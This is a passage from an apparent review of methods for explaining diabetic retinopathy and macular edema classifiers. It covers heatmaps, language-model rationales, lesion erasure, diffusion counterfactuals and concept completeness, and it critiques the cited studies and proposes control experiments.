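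Heatmaps may cause this harm because they always highlight something, even in a healthy eye, and a reader may take the bright area for a lesion. The sparse BagNet should be less prone to this because it produces almost no positive scores in healthy eyes. In its reader study, however, adding boxes to the prediction still lowered accuracy for healthy eyes from 84.2% to 81.7%, while raising it for diseased eyes from about 72% to 77%. Neither the drop for healthy eyes nor the gain for eyes with mild disease was significant.

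The studies differ on time and confidence. In the study by Sayres and colleagues, assistance slowed readers, although they sped up during the experiment, most of all with heatmaps. Assistance also made them more confident, and Modern Retina (2019) reports that confidence was highest with grades and heatmaps together. This is a reason for caution, because the heatmaps also reduced accuracy for healthy patients. The studies also used different tasks, and choosing among five grades with a diffuse heatmap may take longer than checking a few boxes for any sign of disease.

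### Written reasons for a grade

Doctors are used to written reports, so some researchers use vision-language models, which process images and text, to write a rationale for the grade. In *From Pixels to Explanations*, Khokhar, Gravino and colleagues (2026) first trained networks to grade 3,662 photographs from the public APTOS collection. They then gave each photograph, its predicted grade and the probabilities of all five grades to either LLaVA, a general-purpose model, or LLaVA-Med, its biomedical version.

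The prompt limited the language model to describing clearly visible findings in two to four sentences, and barred it from inventing lesions or giving treatment advice. A Grad-CAM++ heatmap from the grading network appeared beside the text. Khokhar and colleagues found these heatmaps plausible but coarse. In one healthy eye, the heatmap partly highlighted the optic disc.

The language model receives the grading network's answer but none of its activations, so its text is not based on the network's computation. If the text mentions hemorrhages, the language model may have recognized them in the photograph or inferred them from the grade in its prompt, which can also happen when language models write training labels. Even if it describes the hemorrhages correctly, the grading network may not have used them.

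Several published examples seem to describe the grade more than the eye. One text says that the AI predicted moderate retinopathy and that microaneurysms and hemorrhages characterize this disease. Another, for a severe eye, mentions microaneurysms, hemorrhages and exudates, but none of the criteria that separate severe from moderate disease. It also wrongly describes exudates as accumulations of fluid. A third recommends urgent treatment despite the ban on such advice. The prompts printed with the examples were more leading than the cautious template because they listed possible lesions and asked for signs that supported the diagnosis.

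Khokhar and colleagues scored the texts automatically in three ways:

- Similarity to a standard description of the grade, which was 0.072 for LLaVA and 0.048 for LLaVA-Med.
- Coverage, the share of ten terms such as "hemorrhage" and "optic disc" that appear in the text. LLaVA averaged 0.602 and LLaVA-Med 0.700.
- Agreement between text and image according to CLIP, a general model that compares pictures with captions. The scores were 0.340 and 0.344.

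None of these metrics checks whether the text describes the eye correctly. A text can score well on the first by repeating the textbook description of a grade. The second counts a term even when the text says the lesion is absent. The rationale for a healthy eye scores 0.7 because it lists the absent lesions and contains seven of the ten terms. A text claiming that the same eye had all those lesions would score just as high. CLIP learned from general images and captions, and the study does not show that it can tell a photograph with microaneurysms from one without them.

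Khokhar and colleagues acknowledge that coverage doesn't measure correctness and that automated scores can't fully capture whether a text fits the visible evidence, so they recommend review by ophthalmologists. This review is needed because the network graded 84.4% of the images correctly in this evaluation, which means the language model was asked to support a wrong grade in roughly one case in six.

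Researchers could test the rationales by changing only the grade in the prompt. If changing "moderate" to "proliferative" adds new vessels to the text, the language model is describing the grade rather than the photograph. To measure how well the text describes the eye, they could also have the model list the lesions before it receives any grade, and have an ophthalmologist compare the list with the photograph. To explain the grading network, the text would also have to draw on something the network computed, such as the patches that contributed most to a sparse BagNet's score.

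## What happens to a prediction when lesions are removed or added?

A heatmap or a written rationale can point to the right lesion even if the grade did not depend on it. A more direct test is to remove the lesion from the photograph, or add one, and run the same network again.

### The causal effect of a lesion

Let f be the network's output, such as its probability for grade 3. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* defines the effect of a concept C as

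causal effect = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

E is the average over many photographs, and C is 1 if the lesion is present and 0 if it is absent. The "do" means that somebody sets C by changing the image and leaves everything else alone. Comparing photographs that happen to have the lesion with photographs that don't gives a different quantity:

observed difference = E[f | C = 1] − E[f | C = 0]

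In the earlier example, the network scores eyes only by microaneurysms, which are present in 90% of the eyes with hemorrhages and 10% of the others. The observed difference for hemorrhages is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Erasing the hemorrhages changes no score, so their causal effect is 0.

The CaCE paper measured the causal effect of color using red and green bars like those in the earlier demonstration, where color got a high TCAV score. Flipping the color of each test bar did not change the network's answers, so the effect was zero.

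A network may also use a lesion even when removing it doesn't change the output. Suppose a network outputs 1 if an eye has hemorrhages, hard exudates or both, and 0 otherwise. In an eye with both, erasing either one leaves the output at 1, so removing one type of lesion at a time would miss both. Erasing both lowers the output to 0, and adding hemorrhages to a healthy eye raises it from 0 to 1.

The definition also assumes that one can change a lesion and nothing else. No photograph shows the same eye at the same moment without its hemorrhages, so software has to fill in the retina behind them, and the measured effect includes the effect of any errors in the filled-in area.

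### Erasing what the attribution map highlights

González-Gonzalo, Liefers and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative augmentation of visual evidence for weakly-supervised lesion localization*, used inpainting, which fills an area with plausible healthy retina, to find lesions with a network that had learned only from grades. They trained it on 28,098 EyePACS photographs at 512 by 512 pixels. Its output is a single number that rises with severity, and a photograph counts as referable (grade 2 or worse) above a set threshold. On test photographs it separated referable from other eyes with an AUC of 0.93. The procedure works like this:

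1. The network scores the photograph. If the score is below the threshold, the procedure stops.
2. An attribution method produces a map for that score.
3. Otsu's method, which splits the map's values into a high and a low group, turns the map into a mask.
4. An inpainting algorithm fills the masked areas by continuing the colors and edges around them.
5. The network scores the edited photograph. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the score falls below the threshold, for at most 20 rounds.
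6. The maps M_t from all rounds t are added up as Σ e^(−0.6t) · M_t, so each map counts 55% as much as the one before.

The most conspicuous lesions dominate the first map. Erasing them lets weaker ones show up in later maps.

González-Gonzalo and colleagues tested this on the 75 DIARETDB1 photographs that the network classified as referable. The table shows the share of lesions found with Guided Backprop when the map averaged ten false marks per photograph.

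| Lesion | First map only | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hemorrhages | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Microaneurysms | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Hard exudates | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Soft exudates | 0.67 | 0.93 |

They repeated the test with a second network design, four other attribution methods, and a network for age-related macular degeneration. Across all of these, the share of lesions found rose by an average of 11.2% in relative terms, so a share of 0.50 would become about 0.56. The share fell for some combinations. With integrated gradients, for example, the share of microaneurysms found fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

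The gain shows that the network responds to more lesions than its first map suggests. It is much weaker evidence that the lesions cause the grade, because the regions to erase came from the network's own attribution maps. Erasing the highest-ranked pixels should lower the score whether they show a hemorrhage or the edge of the photograph. The loop also keeps erasing until the score has fallen or 20 rounds have passed. The filled patches are smoother than real retina, and that smoothness alone could lower the score. González-Gonzalo and colleagues report no control edits, such as filling patches of the same shape on healthy retina.

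Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *TWLR*, repeated the loop with newer tools, partly because they thought it was unclear whether grading networks rely on lesions or on spurious features. Their network grades a 384 by 384 pixel photograph by comparing it with written descriptions of the grades and lesions. For every photograph with grade 2 or higher, they masked the regions where a Guided Backprop map was brightest, filled them in with LaMa, an inpainting network, and graded the result again.

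After two rounds, 62.6% of the diseased images from FGADR and 52.2% from DDR had dropped to grade 0 or 1. After ten rounds, the shares were 76.9% and 73.2%, so about a quarter of the images remained referable.

The drop is hard to attribute to the lesions, though. On FGADR, the masks covered about 84% of the lesion pixels, averaged over four lesion types, but the average Dice score was only 0.06, so most of the erased area must have been outside the outlined lesions. LaMa also damaged vessels, so Luo and colleagues redrew them with colors sampled from the original photograph and blended the new vessels over the whole vessel network. The regraded images therefore differ from the originals in their vessels too. Redrawing the vessels without erasing any lesions would show how much the vessel changes affect the grade.

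### Counterfactual images from diffusion models

A counterfactual image is a photograph edited as little as possible to change the network's output. No one has to mark a region first. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, made such images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at each of many steps. They trained it on about 49,500 fundus photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

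To edit a photograph, they add noise up to step 500 of 1,000 and then let the model remove it again. At each step a classifier pushes the image toward the desired class, and a penalty pulls it back toward the original. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, an earlier version of the study, write this push as

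push = λ_c · g_c ÷ ‖g_c‖ − λ_d · g_d ÷ ‖g_d‖

Here g_c is the direction in which the desired class becomes more probable, and g_d is the direction in which the image moves away from the original. Both are scaled to length 1, so the constants λ_c and λ_d set the balance between them.

When an ordinary classifier guided the generator to add disease to a healthy eye, the changes were barely noticeable. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore trained a second, robust classifier to resist adversarial changes. Its gradients produced clear lesions, but its balanced accuracy was lower (74.4%, compared with 80.7%). The final method follows the robust classifier's gradient but keeps its direction within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's. Because the resulting images depend on both classifiers and the generator, they explain any one network only indirectly.

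The edits look medically sensible for early disease. To turn a healthy eye into a diseased one, the method added spots resembling microaneurysms, hemorrhages and exudates. To change one eye from moderate to mild, it removed the exudates and added a single microaneurysm, which fits the international scale. The method mostly failed for severe and proliferative disease, adding only a few scattered hemorrhages, and the classifier's probability for the desired grade stayed below 0.25. The EyePACS training photographs included only 238 severe and 242 proliferative eyes. Vitreous hemorrhage never appeared in the images, and Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may not have used it.

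### How real do the images look?

Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers were shown two real fundus photographs and one counterfactual image at a time, and had to pick out the counterfactual. They were right in 36.3% of cases, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. When the counterfactuals came from an older method without a diffusion model, the ophthalmologists were right in 90.4% of cases.

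Five ophthalmologists then judged whether eyes had referable retinopathy, and they were right for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the counterfactual images. This suggests that the added and removed lesions made medical sense, but the researchers had chosen the 20 counterfactual images from those that most participants in the first test had judged to be real.

Experts spotted artificial cross-sectional scans of the retina (optical coherence tomography, or OCT) more easily. The ophthalmologists did better than chance for all four classes, and identified 66.7% of the scans that the method had made healthy. The generator filled in the fluid cavities but didn't restore the retina's normal thickness. *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* describes a similar weakness in scans from an older type of generator. Five ophthalmologists told real from artificial scans with 76.6% accuracy,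 compared with 50% for guessing. Two reached 98% and 94% by looking at the background tissue.

### Changes that come from the generator

A realistic image can still be a poor explanation, because the generator can make changes that were not prompted by the classifier. With the usual noise schedule, the photograph has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500, and the noise has a weight of 0.96. Hardly any trace of a two-pixel microaneurysm remains, so the generator has to redraw the fine detail, guided by the penalty and by what retinas usually look like.

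Ilanchezian and colleagues found that their diffusion model removed lesions even when the weaker, ordinary classifier guided it. A lesion's disappearance is therefore not good evidence that the classifier relied on that lesion. They also report that earlier counterfactual images for macular edema showed signs of the new class before the classifier's decision changed.

The penalty can't fully solve the problem. At λ_d = 0.7, 27% of the diseased eyes were still classified as diseased after the edit, compared with 6% at 0.3. At 0.2, nearly all lesions disappeared, but the vessels changed heavily. Ilanchezian and colleagues chose 0.5, where 14% were still classified as diseased. A useful control would be to run the generator with λ_c set to 0, so that no classifier guides it, and count how many lesions still disappear.

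Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to generators because they use one black box to explain another. Their method takes an image classified as healthy and finds the most similar diseased image. It then looks up which pixels in that image were sufficient for the classifier to detect the disease, and shifts a small patch of the healthy image toward those pixel values until the classification changes. In tests on brain scans and skin photographs, its edits stayed closer to the original than those of two generators.

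The method is good for finding a network's weak spots because the patch doesn't have to look like disease. For the same reason, it can't test whether the network uses a particular lesion. If a gray rectangle changes the prediction from "healthy" to "diseased", we learn that the network is easy to fool, but not whether it uses hemorrhages.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) keeps the generator but builds a concept bottleneck into it, and uses a mask to confine edits to the most relevant regions. With lesion labels, such a generator could be made to change only the hemorrhages, and a separate network could then grade the edited image. Leakage would be a concern here too, since the unit for hemorrhages might also change other signs of severe disease.

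### Erasing detected lesions from RETFound's input

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, used a separate lesion detector to select regions to erase, and erasing them changed almost nothing. They tested RETFound, a transformer pretrained on about 1.6 million retinal images. They left its weights unchanged and trained only a logistic regression on its features to classify eyes as healthy, having diabetic retinopathy, or having glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. They used 381 good-quality photographs from the public FIVES dataset (168 healthy, 130 retinopathy, 83 glaucoma), which they gave the model at 224 by 224 pixels.

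Li and colleagues first found a clue unrelated to disease, the size of the visible circle of retina. Its radius was mostly 990 to 996 pixels in the healthy photographs and about 975 to 985 in the diseased ones. Shrinking the images to 224 pixels reduces the typical difference to little more than one pixel. When they standardized the field of view by keeping only the region that all photographs shared, RETFound's accuracy fell from 0.927 to 0.806, or 46 more errors. Three networks pretrained on everyday pictures lost 6 to 7 percentage points. Li and colleagues note that this doesn't isolate the effect of any one spatial cue.

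They then edited the standardized photographs further. All of these edits spared the vessels, the area right next to them and the optic disc.

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.806 |
| Detected lesions erased with LaMa | 0.803 |
| Background contrast reduced | 0.763 |
| Background brightness standardized | 0.760 |
| Background color standardized | 0.725 |
| Color, contrast and brightness all standardized | 0.682 |

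The drop from 0.806 to 0.803 is a difference of one photograph. The share of eyes with retinopathy that the classifier detected fell from 0.838 to 0.831, which is also a difference of one photograph. If erasing the lesions had caused the classifier to label even a tenth of the detected eyes as healthy, it would have missed about 11 more.

Li and colleagues caution that the detector may have missed some lesions and that traces of removed lesions may remain in the surrounding texture, so they don't conclude that RETFound ignores lesions. They also warn that the background contains real signs of disease as well as effects of the camera, so the larger drops don't measure camera effects alone. The broader edits could have weakened any lesions the detector missed. Those edits also altered most of the photograph, while lesions usually fill a small part of it, so the table doesn't compare changes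 of equal size.

I am also cautious about this result because lesions near vessels stayed in place. Hemorrhages and microaneurysms arise from vessels, so the classifier may have had enough of them left to detect retinopathy. Accuracy can also miss an effect. If erasing lesions lowered the predicted probability of retinopathy from 0.95 to 0.55 in every diseased eye, accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 would not change.

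How to interpret the result also depends on which photographs Li and colleagues used to fit the logistic regression. If they fitted it to unedited photographs, the result measures how much that classifier depends on the erased lesions. If they refitted it to the edited ones, the result shows only that other information in the photograph can replace the lesions.

### A classifier that measures only vessels

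Li and colleagues also built a classifier to test how well vessels alone can predict the class. It divides the retina into rings around the optic disc, each half a disc diameter wide. In each ring, it measures the vessels' shape, their color, and the texture on and beside them, and it estimates a quantity related to their oxygen content. A logistic regression then predicts the class from these values.

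On FIVES, its accuracy was 0.766 with vessels outlined by experts and 0.724 with vessels outlined by software, compared with 0.806 for RETFound. On HRF, a set of 45 photographs, the version with software outlines matched RETFound at 0.911. On a set of 1,016 photographs of only healthy eyes and eyes with retinopathy, it reached 0.896, compared with 0.946 for RETFound.

The photographs thus contain much information about the disease outside the lesions that graders name, which could help explain why erasing those lesions made so little difference. But this doesn't show that RETFound uses the vessels. The classifier also doesn't exclude lesions entirely. It measures texture up to a few pixels from the vessels, where Li and colleagues suggest that microaneurysms, hemorrhages and exudates may account for the unusual texture in retinopathy.

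A transfer test gives a stronger reason for caution about RETFound's result on FIVES. Li and colleagues trained the classifiers on FIVES and tested them on HRF, which has 15 photographs of each class. The best version of the vessel classifier reached 0.778. The classifier built on RETFound reached 0.333, with an F1 score of 0.167, which are the scores it would get by assigning every photograph to the same class. What it learned from FIVES did not help it classify the HRF photographs, so it may be a poor model for testing whether networks in general use lesions. Li and colleagues add that training on photographs from several cameras might improve the transfer.

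### Do the results conflict?

The table compares the designs, including the earlier noise test by Ayhan and colleagues.

| Study | Task | Training | Width in pixels | Who chose the regions | Control edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| González-Gonzalo and colleagues | Referable or not | Whole network, on 28,098 photographs | 512 | The network, through attribution maps | None reported |
| Luo and colleagues | Five grades and four lesions | Image and text networks, on graded photographs with lesion labels | 384 | The network, through attribution maps | None reported |
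| Ilanchezian and colleagues | Referable or not; five grades | Whole classifiers, on 46,921 photographs | 224 | Two classifiers and a generator | None of matched size |
| Li and colleagues | Healthy, retinopathy or glaucoma | Logistic regression on frozen features, on 381 photographs | 224 | A lesion detector | Broad background edits, not matched in size |
| Ayhan and colleagues | Any retinopathy or none | Whole networks, five of each design | 512 | Doctors or attribution maps | Equal areas in a different order |

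The results differ most between Luo and colleagues, whose edits lowered the predicted grade to 0 or 1 for about three quarters of the diseased eyes, and Li and colleagues, whose edits changed the number of correctly graded photographs by one. Luo and colleagues erased whatever the network responded to, much of it outside the outlined lesions, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. Li and colleagues erased only what a detector recognized as a lesion, and only once. Both results can be correct, because a network that relies partly on lesions and partly on other signs could produce them.

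Resolution and training differ as well. Training a network to grade tens of thousands of photographs at 512 pixels provides much more image detail and a much stronger training signal for learning small lesions than fitting a logistic regression to RETFound's frozen features at 224 pixels. I would therefore not apply the RETFound result to a typical grading network. The result does refute the general claim that erasing the visible lesions must remove a network's evidence for retinopathy.

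### What would settle the question?

A decisive test would start with a fully trained five-grade network and photographs, at 512 pixels or more, of patients not included in its training data. Ophthalmologists, rather than the network or a detector, would outline every lesion, including those on or near vessels. FGADR's outlines of whole lesion clusters would be too coarse.

Each edited photograph needs a partner with a control edit. The researcher moves the lesion mask to healthy retina in the same eye, at a similar distance from the macula and the vessels, and fills it with the same software. The effect of the lesions is then

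effect = f(photograph with control edit) − f(photograph with lesions erased)

Suppose the probability of grade 3 is 0.90 for the original image, 0.80 after the control edit and 0.35 after erasing the hemorrhages. Erasing the hemorrhages lowers the probability by 0.55, but the filling accounts for 0.10 of that drop, so the effect of the hemorrhages is 0.45.

A model can make the same prediction from the remaining lesions when one type is erased, so the researcher should erase each type alone and then all types together. An insertion test does the reverse by copying hemorrhages from one eye into healthy retina in another. As a control, the researcher also copies a patch of healthy retina from the same donor photograph, so that both edited images have the same seams and color difference.

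Changing the number of hemorrhages in steps would show whether and how the network uses them. The test could use an eye with 25 hemorrhages in each quadrant and no beading, IRMA or signs of proliferative disease.

| Edit | Hemorrhages per quadrant | Total | Grade on the international scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 3 |
| Erase four in every quadrant | 21, 21, 21, 21 | 84 | 3 |
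| Erase five in one quadrant | 20, 25, 25, 25 | 95 | 2 |
| Move five to the next quadrant | 20, 30, 25, 25 | 100 | 2 |

A network that follows the scale would keep grade 3 after the second edit and drop to grade 2 after the third and fourth. A network that simply adds up evidence would respond most to the second edit and hardly at all to the fourth. To detect such small changes, the researcher has to record the scores for all five grades, since these may shift without changing the final grade.

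Finally, human graders should grade the photographs without knowing which ones were edited. If their grade drops as the grading scale predicts but the network's scores don't change, the network based its grade on something other than the removed lesions. If the human grade doesn't drop either, the edit probably left visible signs of the lesions, and the photograph can't count as evidence against the network.

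## What do retinal networks use beyond the named lesions?

Erasing hemorrhages from a photograph can change a network's grade as the grading scale predicts, even if the network gets much of its evidence from features no grader has named. Researchers can estimate how much by testing how well a list of lesions substitutes for the photograph.

### How complete is a list of lesions?

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define the completeness of a set of concepts as

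completeness = (A_list − A_chance) ÷ (A_network − A_chance)

A_network is the network's accuracy, A_chance is the accuracy of guessing, and A_list is the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone. To estimate A_list, the method measures how closely each part of an image matches each concept vector. A small added network turns these measurements back into activations, from which the original network's remaining layers compute the answer. A completeness of 1 means the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy, and 0 means the accuracy from the concepts is no better than guessing.

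*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) notes that researchers can also compute the score for concepts labeled by hand for TCAV. This would be a useful addition because ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still be far from sufficient to explain the predictions, as Yeh and colleagues point out.

A network can use the listed concepts and still have a low completeness score. Suppose a network outputs 1 if an image has exactly one of two features, and each feature appears in half the images, independently of the other. Predicting the output from the first feature alone gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, so that feature's completeness is 0 even though changing it always changes the output.

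The bottleneck models by Storås and Sundgaard give a rough estimate of how much of a network's performance in grading diabetic retinopathy can be matched using named lesions alone. With five grades, guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 20%. On the combined test set, the four-lesion model achieved (44.8 − 20) ÷ (62.3 − 20), or 59%, of the unrestricted network's above-chance performance. The six-lesion model achieved 47% on that test set but 102% on FGADR, so whether a lesion list looks complete depends heavily on the training and test photographs. Leakage may also have inflated these figures.

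### Macular edema in flat photographs

Diabetic macular edema is a cleaner case because doctors can measure the swelling directly on OCT scans, without using lesions. In *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020) collected 7,072 fundus photographs from a hospital in Bangkok, each with an OCT scan of the same eye. They trained a network to predict from the photograph alone whether the center of the macula was at least 250 micrometers thick, which was their threshold for edema.

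On 1,033 test photographs, the network reached an AUC of 0.89, with 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Three retinal specialists who graded the same photographs had similar sensitivity (82% to 85%) but much lower specificity (45% to 50%). The network must have used information that the specialists missed or did not know how to interpret.

Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, tried to identify that information. They compared two networks with the same architecture and training photographs. One learned from labels that experts had assigned by looking at the photographs, where hard exudates stand in for edema, and reached an AUC of 0.74. The other learned from labels based on the scans and reached 0.85. (The 0.89 belongs to a version that also learned to predict other information about the eye.)

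The first clue was that the network needed mainly the area around the fovea. Varadarajan and colleagues blacked out everything except a circle around the fovea and trained a new network on what remained. The AUC was 0.75 with a radius of a quarter of the optic disc's diameter and exceeded 0.85 with a radius of one disc diameter, about as good as with the whole photograph. Circles around the optic disc needed a radius of 2.5 disc diameters to exceed 0.8, and at that size they roughly reach the fovea.

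Because each crop had its own network, the experiment shows where the photographs contain information about edema, but it doesn't prove that the network trained on whole photographs uses the same region. Grad-CAM maps of three example eyes suggest that it does. The maps for the network trained on scan labels centered on the fovea, while those for the other network highlighted hard exudates.

### Exudates and a brighter fovea

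To find out what differed near the fovea, Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained a pair of image generators called a CycleGAN. One turns photographs of eyes with edema into photographs that look free of it, and the other does the reverse. No photograph needs a matching "before" or "after" picture. Instead, training penalizes the generators if an image that passes through both of them doesn't return to its original state:

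cycle error = average of |f(g(x)) − x| + average of |g(f(y)) − y|

Here x and y are photographs from the two groups, and g and f are the two generators. The researchers also added a direct path from input to output, so that a generator could copy any pixel that did not need to change.

They then ran each generator up to four times in a row to exaggerate its edits, which made two changes visible. The generator that added edema also drew hard exudates and brightened the area around the fovea, while the other removed exudates and darkened that area. Narayanaswamy and colleagues think the darkening accentuates the dip of the fovea. This makes anatomical sense, since a healthy fovea is a small pit that swelling fills in.

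A separate edema network, which wasn't used to train the generators, scored the edited images. If the edits had swapped the two groups perfectly, its AUC would have dropped from 0.85 to 0.15. The AUC fell further with each round. The network therefore responds to the edits as a whole, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the exudates from that of the brightness. Changing only the brightness of the fovea and scoring the image again could separate them.

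### How much do two simple features recover?

Narayanaswamy and colleagues next measured the two visible changes. They drew ten concentric circles around the fovea and averaged the red, green and blue values inside each, giving 30 numbers per photograph. (The paper puts the circles 5 millimeters apart, which must be a mistake because the largest would be wider than the eye.) They gave two simple classifiers these numbers, the presence of hard exudates, or both.

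For AUC, chance is 0.5, so the share of the network's above-chance performance that a classifier recovers is

share = (AUC of the classifier − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of the network − 0.5)

The network for this comparison took cropped photographs and had an AUC of 0.847. The last column uses the better of the two classifiers.

| Input | AUC, linear classifier | AUC, small neural network | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
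| Hard exudates, present or absent | 0.741 | 0.741 | 69% |
| Colors around the fovea | 0.724 | 0.763 | 76% |
| Both | 0.814 | 0.822 | 93% |

Exudates alone explain just over two thirds of the performance, and exudates and colors together explain 93%. The shares that each explains alone add up to far more than 93%, so exudates and colors carry much of the same information.

Part of the overlap may come from the exudates. They are bright and yellowish, so they raise the average red and green values of any circle that contains them. The colors can therefore reflect how many exudates there are and how close they are to the fovea, which a yes-or-no label omits. Some of the improvement from 69% to 93% may come from this better description of a known lesion rather than from the newly noticed brightness. Repeating the analysis on eyes without exudates would show how much the brightness contributes.

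The 69% also depends on the photographs and the people who marked them. The AUC of a yes-or-no judgment is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The three specialists who graded the test photographs judged edema mainly by nearby exudates, and their averages were between 0.645 and 0.66. Against an AUC of 0.847, the share would be only 42% to 46%. The figures in the table come from the tuning set, which developers use to make choices during training.

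### Equal performance, different reasons

Even a share of 100% wouldn't prove that the network works like the simple classifier. If each misses 15 of 100 eyes with edema, their sensitivity is the same whether they miss the same 15 eyes or 30 different eyes between them. Comparing their scores eye by eye, separately for eyes with and without edema, would be more informative.

Yeh and colleagues usually measure completeness by passing the concepts through the later layers of the network under study. In this experiment, the colors and exudates instead went into new classifiers that share nothing with the edema network. The 93% therefore describes how much of the predictable information in the photographs two features can capture. Yeh and colleagues also allow for this version, but describe it as a measure of the dataset, independent of the model.

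The edema study still went further than a heatmap, which could show only that the network uses the macula. It produced a specific claim about brightness that other researchers can measure and refute. The best-supported conclusion is that exudates alone cannot reproduce this network's performance, and that the color of the macula accounts for much of the difference.

### Why the source of the labels matters

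When graders assign labels by looking for lesions, as they do with the five-grade retinopathy scale, a sufficiently detailed lesion list can reproduce the labels, apart from the graders' errors and habits. If a particular list recovers little of a grading network's performance, the likely explanations are that the list lacks something the scale uses, such as hemorrhage counts or venous beading, or that the network has picked up other clues that predict the grade.

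When the label is a measured outcome, lesions are not guaranteed to predict it, because nobody used them to assign it. Varadarajan and colleagues cite one study in which only 42% of patients with hard exudates had macular edema on a scan, and another in which a third of eyes with edema lacked signs such as exudates in ordinary photographs. A network that detected exudates perfectly but relied on them alone to predict edema would therefore produce both false positives and false negatives.

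A network trained on human labels learns to reproduce them. The network trained on photograph-based labels had an AUC of 0.74, almost exactly the AUC of exudates alone, which suggests it learned little about edema beyond what exudates indicate. "Edema, because of the exudates" may be a fair explanation for that network, but it would be misleading for the one trained on scan-based labels, even though both predict edema from the same photographs.

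The difference affects which patients are referred urgently. Among people with moderate retinopathy in the Bangkok data, 77% of those whom an exudate-based rule would have referred urgently did not have edema at the center of the macula. The figure was 88% in a second set of photographs, from the United States. On that set, the network's sensitivity was similar to that of human graders (57% against 55%) and its specificity was higher (91% against 79%), so the better labels mainly reduced false alarms there.

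Human labels don't guarantee that a network uses only lesions, however, as the background edits by Li and colleagues suggest.

### Kidney disease and other signals from the body

Blood and urine tests provide labels that are even further removed from retinal lesions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Multi-Task Retinal Imaging Reveals Microvascular Signals for Systemic Risk Stratification*, used 11,011 fundus photographs from 2,719 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They trained three types of network to predict kidney abnormality, poor blood sugar control, and abnormalities in two or more organ systems.

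| Network | Kidney abnormality, AUC | Blood sugar, AUC | Several organ systems, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.609 | 0.563 | 0.462 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.503 | 0.606 | 0.505 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.629 | 0.489 | 0.482 |

The signal is weak. The best kidney network labeled every test photograph abnormal at the chosen threshold, and predictions about several organ systems were no better than guessing.

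To find the source of the kidney signal, Wang and colleagues covered different parts of the retina. Covering the vessels lowered the AUC the most, from 0.665 to 0.610, while covering the optic disc barely changed it. They conclude that the vessels are the main source of predictive information and call the result "quasi-causal evidence".

That conclusion is too strong. Covering the vessels removed only a third of the above-chance AUC (0.055 ÷ 0.165). The starting AUC of 0.665 matches none of the kidney results on the test set. Only 655 test photographs had kidney labels, about 143 of them abnormal, so chance could shift a single AUC by about 0.05. A mask over the vessels also hides lesions beside them, and its effect needs to be compared with that of a control mask of the same size.

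The heatmaps differed between networks, so they don't establish which retinal features are linked to kidney disease. For correctly classified eyes, the maps highlighted the fovea for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the vessels for EfficientNet-B3, and the optic disc for ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the networks detecting the same signal in different ways. But the AUCs were close to chance, so some of these patterns may have little to do with kidney disease.

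Stronger results come from a broader population. Yew, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation*, tuned RETFound on only 100 photographs for each condition, half from people with the condition. The AUC was 0.822 for chronic kidney disease, 0.705 for high blood pressure and 0.648 for diabetes.

RETFound was therefore worst at detecting diabetes, the one condition of the three that defines diabetic retinopathy. One reason may be that many people with diabetes have no visible retinopathy. Age could explain part of the kidney result, since kidney disease becomes more common with age and participants in the Singapore data were 40 to 91 years old. If the network mainly detects signs of age, it has not found a lesion specific to kidney disease or diabetes. Comparing its predictions with predictions from age, sex and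 retinopathy grade alone would show what the photograph adds.

### Letting the generator propose the concepts

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, looked for such signals without starting from a list. They used StylEx, an image generator that learns with the help of the classifier it is meant to explain:

1. They train a classifier, for example to tell smokers from nonsmokers by their retinas.
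2. They train a generator to reproduce the photographs. Training also penalizes it when the classifier responds differently to the copy than to the original, so the copy has to preserve details that matter to the classifier.
3. They raise and lower each of the generator's internal settings in turn and record how much the classifier's output changes. A setting ranks high if it often shifts the predicted probability by more than 0.15.
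4. They show experts the same eye with a high-ranking setting turned up and down. The experts describe what changes and suggest why.

On retinal photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, wider veins raised the predicted probability of smoking, and narrower arterioles (small arteries) raised the predicted probability of high blood pressure. Doctors already knew of both associations, which makes them a useful check on the method. More visible vessels in the choroid, the layer beneath the retina, raised the predicted probability that a person was male, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. The experts thought differences in nearsightedness or pigmentation between the men and women in this dataset might be responsible.

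None of these signs is a diabetic lesion, and no one had set the software to look for vessels. The method also tests the classifier more directly than the CycleGAN did, because it selects a setting only if changing it changes the classifier's output. This is evidence that the classifier responds to the edit, but not that the feature is biologically linked to the condition.

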